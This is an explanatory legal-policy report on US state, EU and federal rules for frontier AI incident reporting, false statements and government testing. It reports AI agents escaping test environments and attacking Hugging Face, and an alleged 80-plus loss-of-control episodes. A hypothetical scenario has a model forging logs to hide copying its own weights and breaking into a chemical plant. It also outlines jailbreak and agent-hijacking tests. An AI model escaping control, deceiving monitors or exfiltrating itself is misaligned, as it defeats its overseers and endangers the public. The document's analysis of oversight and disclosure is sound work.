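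Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so it's unclear whether Cal OES could warn the federal government about an alarming one. It also doesn't mention foreign governments, although an AI agent that escapes from a developer in California can attack computers in any country.

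From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. So few companies train models of this size that anonymity may be hard to maintain, which could lead Cal OES to disclose very little. If it received only one incident report in a year, almost any detail might identify the company.

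The Attorney General must publish a similar report on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, give whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses does not get that report. An employee is probably the most likely way for the state to learn of the imaginary developer's bioweapons finding.

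### Complying through a federal rule

Cal OES can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's by adopting a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard, California treats it as compliant as long as it meets that standard. A developer that fails to meet it violates the California act.

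This gives some force to federal guidance that would otherwise be optional, since California could penalize a large developer that chose to follow the guidance and then didn't. But California might stop receiving incident reports, because the federal rule does not need to require any report to the state. Cal OES would then depend on the federal government to pass the information along. The option covers only the duties in section 22757.13, so developers would still have to publish the required documents and submit the internal-use summaries.

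The act also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer that trained a model for the military could perhaps rely on a secrecy clause in its contract to withhold a report.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a report that arrives 30 days late could be one violation or 30.

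For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 3%. The California penalty alone seems unlikely to persuade such a company to file a report that might start a scandal, though a public lawsuit would harm it more than the fine.

Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but they face no penalty under this section because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General might try to pursue smaller developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

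### The first year

The reporting portal is running, but the Cal OES page about it gives no count of the reports received, and there doesn't seem to be a public count elsewhere. The first annual report isn't due until January, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incident reports developers have filed, if any. They also can't tell how many companies have set their own schedule for the internal-use summaries.

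*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and 11 others (2026), is the fullest study of how California should run the system. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

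So far, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Companies write the frameworks, choose the tests, summarize the results and decide whether an event is a critical safety incident. The main checks are whistleblowers and investigations by the Attorney General. Ziosi et al. regard the law as a critical first step but accept that the system is unfinished. They list basic choices that California still has to make, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should triage information about incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, both of which have a stake in the outcome.

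By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets them.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the framework called for protections at that level against behavior such as deception and sabotage of safety research. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections were necessary only if high cyber risk was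 combined with long-range autonomy, which it had tried to clarify in the model's safety report. The Midas Project replied, in effect, that a company should clarify its rules before it releases a model. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The dispute exposes a weakness in penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks. Vague promises are harder to break than precise ones and leave more room for argument, so a company that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to write vaguely. The act sets no standard of detail that would prevent this.

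In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

By then Attorney General Rob Bonta had a larger case to pursue. His office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face breach and had served a subpoena by October 2, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). It sued on November 16. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reported that the state wants civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments more strictly and spending more on monitoring.

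The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office, during an investigation, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those episodes injured anyone, SB 53 would have required a report only for those that involved deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

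Private groups have also sued under the older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups could not sue for SB 53's penalties because only the Attorney General can seek them. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any by early December 2026.

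OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to propose changes, and their November recommendations include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

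## What will New York and Illinois add in 2027?

From January 1, 2027, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York and Illinois, while California allows 15 days. Both states copied California's definition of such an incident, so their officials will hear sooner about the same narrow set of events. New York also has an office that can write new reporting rules, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

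### How New York's law changed

The New York legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). It would also have required them to report each safety incident within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

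Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order meant to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it afterwards, an alternative to a veto that she has actively used (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). The legislature passed the amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

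The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the June version, replaced it with one modeled on California's law, and dropped the ban on risky releases. Under the June bill, a developer whose model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would probably have had to add safeguards before releasing it. Under the final law, the developer can release the model if the developer's own safety framework allows it and the developer publishes a summary of the risk. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline, but reports will go to DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

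The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the result as a victory over lobbyists and investors who had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). But the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California's law in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). This suggests that the rewrite gave companies much of what they wanted.

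### When the 72 hours start

New York's deadline starts either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. In California, where the 15 days run from discovery, a company might claim that it hadn't discovered an incident until its investigation was over.

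The word "or" joins New York's two triggers, so a company could argue that it may count from the later one. A court would probably disagree, because the second trigger would then have almost no effect.

Three days is a short time to understand what an AI agent did and why, so the first reports will probably contain little detail. New York requires the same four items as California, and neither state makes a company add the cause after learning it.

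The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This includes any model on general sale there. The act might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use if nobody in New York works on it or uses it and it runs on computers outside the state.

### Registration and ownership

California has no register of frontier developers. In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. This is a filing rather than a license, because the act sets no safety test that a company must pass before DIGIT accepts its statement.

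The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose parent is, only has to list owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

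DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The list should make it easier to notice companies that should have registered but haven't. Registered companies also share the cost of running DIGIT. A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

### New rules and larger penalties

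The act lets DIGIT adopt regulations "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements. The act's examples include sending the office safety frameworks and information about what happened after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore require the root-cause analysis that the statute leaves out. It might also be able to require reports on near misses or alarming test results, though a developer could argue in court that a regulation can't extend a reporting duty that legislators limited to four kinds of incident. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gave Cal OES no comparable power.

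DIGIT does not appear to have proposed or adopted any rules by early December 2026. The law firm Davis Polk expects DIGIT's regulations to go through notice and comment, so a rule proposed in January would not take effect immediately.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's limit stays at $1 million for repeat violations. Even $3 million is tiny compared with the biggest developers' revenue, so the larger penalty probably adds little pressure unless the attorney general counts many violations.

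New York requires a company's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. California's text doesn't include those words, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. An attorney general could use the words "in detail" to challenge a framework that is too vague for a company to violate.

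New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk points out, so an engineer who wants to report a hidden finding has to rely on other laws for protection.

### Internal use and access to reports

Large frontier developers must send New York the same quarterly summaries of the risks of using their models internally that they must send California, but in New York they need DIGIT's agreement to follow a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking to send summaries less often, which would make DIGIT's information less current if it agreed.

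New York's officials can also do more with what they receive. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. The act doesn't limit the recipients to New York agencies, so DIGIT could apparently warn the federal government or another state about an unreleased model, which Cal OES may not be able to do. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already have.

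If DIGIT designates a federal reporting standard as a substitute for New York's, developers that follow it must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it. California's law has no such requirement.

The public will see little of this. The act exempts incident reports from New York's freedom of information law, and was evidently meant to exempt the internal-use summaries too. But the exemption for summaries refers to section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could request the summaries on that ground, though a court might treat the reference as a drafting mistake. The state's general exemption for trade secrets could also protect much of the content. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, a year after California's first one is due.

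### New York's preparations

DIGIT got its first full-time employee less than four months before the law takes effect. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would be deputy director and oversee the law's rollout (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT is part of a department with almost a decade of experience enforcing cybersecurity rules, which may help, but judging whether a model's deception raises catastrophic risk takes different expertise from checking a bank's cybersecurity.

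The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers have until January 1 to register, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and James was still hiring staff for it. In September, James's office had publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which gives them somewhere to report even though the RAISE Act doesn't protect them.

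### Illinois and its audits

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties, according to Fortune (2026). Like New York's law, it sets a 72-hour deadline, requires large frontier developers to register and disclose their owners, and allows penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million. Registration is annual. The bill also protects whistleblowers, as California's law does.

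In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This removes the ambiguity in New York's wording. Developers report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

The agency also gets the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and it apparently has to approve any other schedule. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. Illinois lets the agency and the attorney general share incident reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but, as in California, that clause doesn't mention the summaries. The public won't be able to get either kind of document under the state's freedom of information law.

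Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer may require the auditor to read unredacted documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

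The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor also explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit would be a useful check on a company that promised a safeguard in its framework and never built it. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to look for incidents the company should have reported and didn't.

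The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the act doesn't give officials a right to the full text on request. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first audit reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

A federal standard could replace the whole Illinois act for companies that follow it, but only the incident-reporting rules in California and New York. Illinois has stricter conditions for this, because the federal standard would also have to require outside audits.

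### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose a large frontier developer has engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago who all use an unreleased model to maintain the company's software. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, one of them finds from the logs that the model has been forging entries to hide its attempts to copy its own weights to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt, but this is a critical safety incident in all three states because the model deceived the company to defeat its monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

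| State | Who receives the report | Due | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description |
| California | Cal OES | Tuesday, February 16 | Same as New York |

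Now suppose the company's lawyers agree only at 3 p.m. on Wednesday that the incident qualifies. The Illinois deadline stays the same because the engineer already had the facts on Monday. In New York, the company might argue that it has until 3 p.m. on Saturday, 72 hours after its determination, but that argument depends on the weak reading of the word "or". In California, it could claim that it discovered the incident on Wednesday and has until February 18.

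If the company learns at 2 p.m. on Tuesday that the model has also broken into a chemical plant's control system and could release toxic gas at any moment, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 2 p.m. on Wednesday. One call might meet this deadline under all three laws, but the company would still have to file the reports in the table.

If the company also reassesses the risk of using the model internally, it must send each state a summary of the new assessment, which could arrive up to three months later on the default schedule. DIGIT could forward the incident report to Cal OES on Thursday, 12 days before California's deadline.

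## When is it illegal to make a false statement about AI safety?

In California, a frontier developer breaks the law if it misleads people about the catastrophic risks of its models, whether in a report to the state or in a podcast interview. Similar bans take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The EU's rule covers only what a company tells officials, but it also punishes incomplete answers. None of these laws requires a company to volunteer what it knows.

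### California's wording

Subdivision (e) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks that its models pose or about how it manages those risks. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with," its safety framework. Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework, which probably explains the difference. SB 53 doesn't penalize smaller developers, so the ban has little force against them.

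The ban doesn't list specific documents or audiences, so it seems to apply to a press release, a confidential summary for Cal OES, testimony to legislators and a private briefing for investors. It is less clear whether the ban covers an engineer's post on a personal account, because it applies only to the developer's own statements.

The ban covers much less than AI safety in general, because few dangers meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A company that lied about how often its chatbot encourages users to harm themselves would not violate this ban, though it might violate consumer protection law. The ban on lying about the framework is a little broader, since it covers any safeguard the company put in that document.

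The act doesn't define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it could affect a decision by the people it is meant for. A company that claimed to have asked a model 400 test questions when it had asked 390 probably wouldn't be breaking the law. If it claimed that outside experts had run the test when its own staff had, it probably would be, because people trust independent tests more.

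A statement can be misleading even if every word of it is true. But courts often treat general claims about safety or responsible governance as puffery, or sales talk too vague to prove false, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. The three, all partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because a court can measure a technical term against its official definition. This is sensible legal advice, but the public learns less from a general claim such as "we take safety seriously" than from a test score.

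The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith" and was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a colleague tells a head of safety over lunch that a model can't help anyone make nerve gas, and she announces this without ever looking at the test results. She may sincerely believe it, but relying on a casual remark is hardly reasonable. If she had read the results of a careful test that happened to miss the ability, the exception would probably protect the company. The state doesn't have to prove that the company knew the statement was wrong, only that it was materially false or misleading. It is unclear which side would have to prove that the exception applies.

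Legislators added the exception to narrow an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Among other changes, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

Forecasts are especially hard to police. A company that claims its next model "will not be dangerous" is making a prediction that experts disagree about and nobody can check at the time. The state would have a stronger case if the company's own assessment had concluded that the model would be dangerous.

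### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's first version of the RAISE Act was both stricter and weaker than California's law. According to the National Law Review, it barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, but only in documents they produced under the act. It would not have covered a chief executive's lies to a newspaper, for example.

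The 2026 amendment brought New York's ban on false statements close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the ban among the rules for all frontier developers, not just large ones. Pao and colleagues note that the ban explicitly covers the confidential risk summaries and incident reports that companies send to the state.

Wilson Sonsini describes Illinois's ban on false statements, which has a good-faith exception, as similar to California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the act gives private citizens no right to sue, so only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the ban. Illinois can also charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its ownership disclosure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois's main advantage over California is that its outside auditors will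 be able to compare a company's public claims with its unredacted documents.

In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. When officials demand information under Article 91, they must warn the company that it can be fined for this. The company remains responsible even if its lawyers wrote the answers.

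The word "incomplete" makes this rule stricter than the American bans. The Commission may only need to show that a company left out something it was asked for, whereas a California prosecutor must show that the omission made a statement misleading. However, the rule doesn't appear to cover press releases or interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests for information about their incidents, so their replies may be among the first the rule applies to.

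### A lie, a half-truth and silence

Suppose the developer with the unreleased bioweapons-capable model is a large frontier developer and ran two tests. The model did poorly on a written virology quiz, but in a practical trial, beginners with the model's help completed most of the steps toward making a dangerous virus. The table shows how the rules would treat three ways of handling these results, assuming the EU's Act covers the model.

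| What the company does | California's ban, for any audience | EU fine, for a reply to a formal request for all test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the model passed both tests | Violation | Applies: incorrect |
| Gives the quiz result and leaves out the trial | Probably a violation | Applies: incomplete |
| Gives no results and makes no claims | No violation | Applies: failure to answer |

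The claim that the model passed is the easiest case because it's false, concerns a listed cause of catastrophic risk, and would matter to almost anyone deciding whether the model was safe. The company would struggle to show that it acted reasonably, because its own records contradict the claim. The state would still need to get those records, most likely through a whistleblower or a subpoena.

The closest precedent for the half-truth comes from self-driving cars. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and didn't mention the dragging. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key parts of the case go ahead. Pao and colleagues explain that the judge compared Cruise's public account with what it had to tell regulators, and found the gaps large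 enough to support a claim of deception.

This was a preliminary ruling under securities law, so it doesn't settle what "misleading" means in SB 53. But a California court could similarly compare a company's press releases with its confidential summaries. A developer can't publish every result from hundreds of tests, and leaving out routine ones shouldn't cause trouble. The imaginary developer, however, left out a trial that reverses the impression the quiz gives.

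The Cruise judge also let investors sue over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", which an engineering standard defines, but not over "fully driverless", although the company had used the two interchangeably. Reasonable people would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. By the same logic, a claim that a model is "below our high-risk threshold" should be easier to disprove than a claim that it's "safe", if the company's framework defines the threshold.

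A developer that says nothing about the trial doesn't violate the ban, because it has made no statement. A large developer can keep the trial to itself only until a required summary is due. It must send Cal OES summaries of its internal-use assessments and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. If either summary covered only the quiz, the company would again be telling a half-truth.

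The ban may even discourage developers from discussing safety. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts because any statement could get them into trouble. The good-faith exception should reassure a company that has checked its facts, but a cautious lawyer might still want the chief executive to avoid the subject. That would be a loss, because developers have voluntarily revealed much of what the public knows about these risks.

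### Accusations so far

No authority appears to have penalized a company under California's ban by early December 2026. The closest case was the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, that reply could be a false statement about compliance, which SB 53 treats as a separate violation from breaking the framework.

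OpenAI's defense depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI told Fortune that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, rejected OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous.

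The cybersecurity rating was uncertain too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as high-risk without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. That was cautious, but it made the question of extra safeguards unavoidable.

The good-faith exception would probably give OpenAI a decent defense against the charge of lying. OpenAI had published its interpretation of the framework in the system card, so readers could see which rule it claimed to be following. The exception would help less against the charge of breaking the framework, because it applies only to statements. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding seems to have followed.

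California's November suit against OpenAI, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, also accuses the company of misleading the public. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

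OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said OpenAI took the problem seriously and had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General. Even if other labs have the same problem, that doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

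The older law may suit this case better than SB 53's ban because the state can use it against misleading business claims without showing that they concerned a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. More cases could follow, because the Attorney General's office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

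### The free-speech objection

The main constitutional challenge to AI transparency laws concerns forced disclosure rather than lying. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the company's First Amendment right to free speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed, and legal experts fear that the ruling on appeal could undermine transparency laws nationwide, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

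Whether a disclosure law survives in court depends largely on whether the disclosures it requires are commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with selling something. Courts are more lenient about laws that require factual disclosures to customers, but they usually strike down laws that force companies to say other things. California argues that AB 2013 gives consumers facts they need to choose between AI products, and calls this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

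SB 53's publication rules may be harder to defend because they require judgments as well as facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the same appeals court blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children and their own efforts to reduce those risks. The court objected that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. A developer could make a similar argument against having to assess catastrophic risk, though whether a model can help make nerve gas is a more technical question than which posts are bad for children.

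The ban on false statements is easier to defend constitutionally, at least for commercial speech. Some judges would apply the most lenient review only to disclosure laws that prevent deception, but even they accept that the government can act against misleading advertising. A chief executive's newspaper essay on AI policy is less clearly commercial. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so a statement doesn't lose all protection just because it's false. SB 53 reduces this problem by covering only statements about a company's own models, risk management and framework, so an executive who wrongly predicts that AI in general will never cause a catastrophe doesn't violate it.

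If the courts struck down SB 53's publication duties but kept its ban on false statements, developers would still have to tell the truth about catastrophic risk whenever they discussed it in public. But they could release a model without publishing anything about its risks.

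## What does the US federal government get by request and by agreement?

No federal law requires frontier developers to report safety findings. A binding executive order was in force for just under 15 months, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, federal officials have mostly relied on companies' consent. Several developers let government scientists test their models, and six firms signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. In October, a White House task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but it has no evident legal power to punish a company that doesn't.

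### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The order required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that the state laws later adopted. The order's threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

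A company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do harm. The subjects of these tests included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The imaginary developer with the unreleased bioweapons-capable model would have had to report its finding if the model was above the threshold.

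In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made this routine. Companies would have sent the department notices every quarter and had 30 days to answer any written questions it then asked. The department never finished the regulation. Because Congress had not written the duty into law, Trump could end it without Congress, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

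Nothing comparable has replaced it. At the end of November 2026, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, in which an AI agent leaves its test environment. A more general law may eventually help a little. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Those rules were still waiting for White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once in effect, they will mainly concern attacks on an operator's own systems. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report the incident, and it might not know whose agent it was.

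An older federal law makes it a crime to knowingly tell a federal agency a material lie, whether or not the agency had any right to an answer. The law applies to everything a developer volunteers, so a company that could have declined to share test results can still be prosecuted for inventing them.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The main American testing program began before Trump revoked Biden's order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and kept the agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too. By October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center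 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is now the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

Britain started earlier and had a slow first year. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers endorsed government testing of their next models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the big laboratories still hadn't let UK AISI do this. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the US institute. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model and OpenAI's o1. In December 2025 Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a memorandum that extended their work beyond testing to joint safety research.

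The simplest form of access is an account that lets government testers send prompts to a model on the company's servers. This can understate the model's abilities, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses might still be capable of giving detailed information about them. Developers therefore sometimes provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. To test the safeguards, testers need a version as close as possible to what customers will get.

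Testing before release usually happens late, when the model is nearly finished. In their 2024 joint reports, the American and British testers acknowledged that their time and resources were limited. A tester who finds something alarming a few days before a planned launch has to persuade the company to delay a product it has already spent a great deal of money on.

NIST announced its 2024 agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders can't see exactly what the companies promised or how they could withdraw. No American or British statute requires a developer to submit a model for these tests, and neither institute can veto a release. A developer may refuse a test, and it may release a model that did badly in one, though it must still comply with the EU and state laws if they apply.

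### What the testers found in ChatGPT Agent

The British and American testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is an example of what these agreements can achieve. The product, released in July 2025, browses websites and operates a virtual computer for a user. OpenAI published an account of the testing that September.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, two months before the release. OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that would answer harmful questions, and the written reasoning of the automated monitor that decides what to block. The testers looked for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards. The work also covered GPT-5, which came out in August. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI used them to change its filters and other defenses.

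CAISI had early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked, but it carried out its main attacks on the released product. It found two software flaws that other protections seemed to make harmless. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an agent reads hostile instructions and follows them. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's virtual computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

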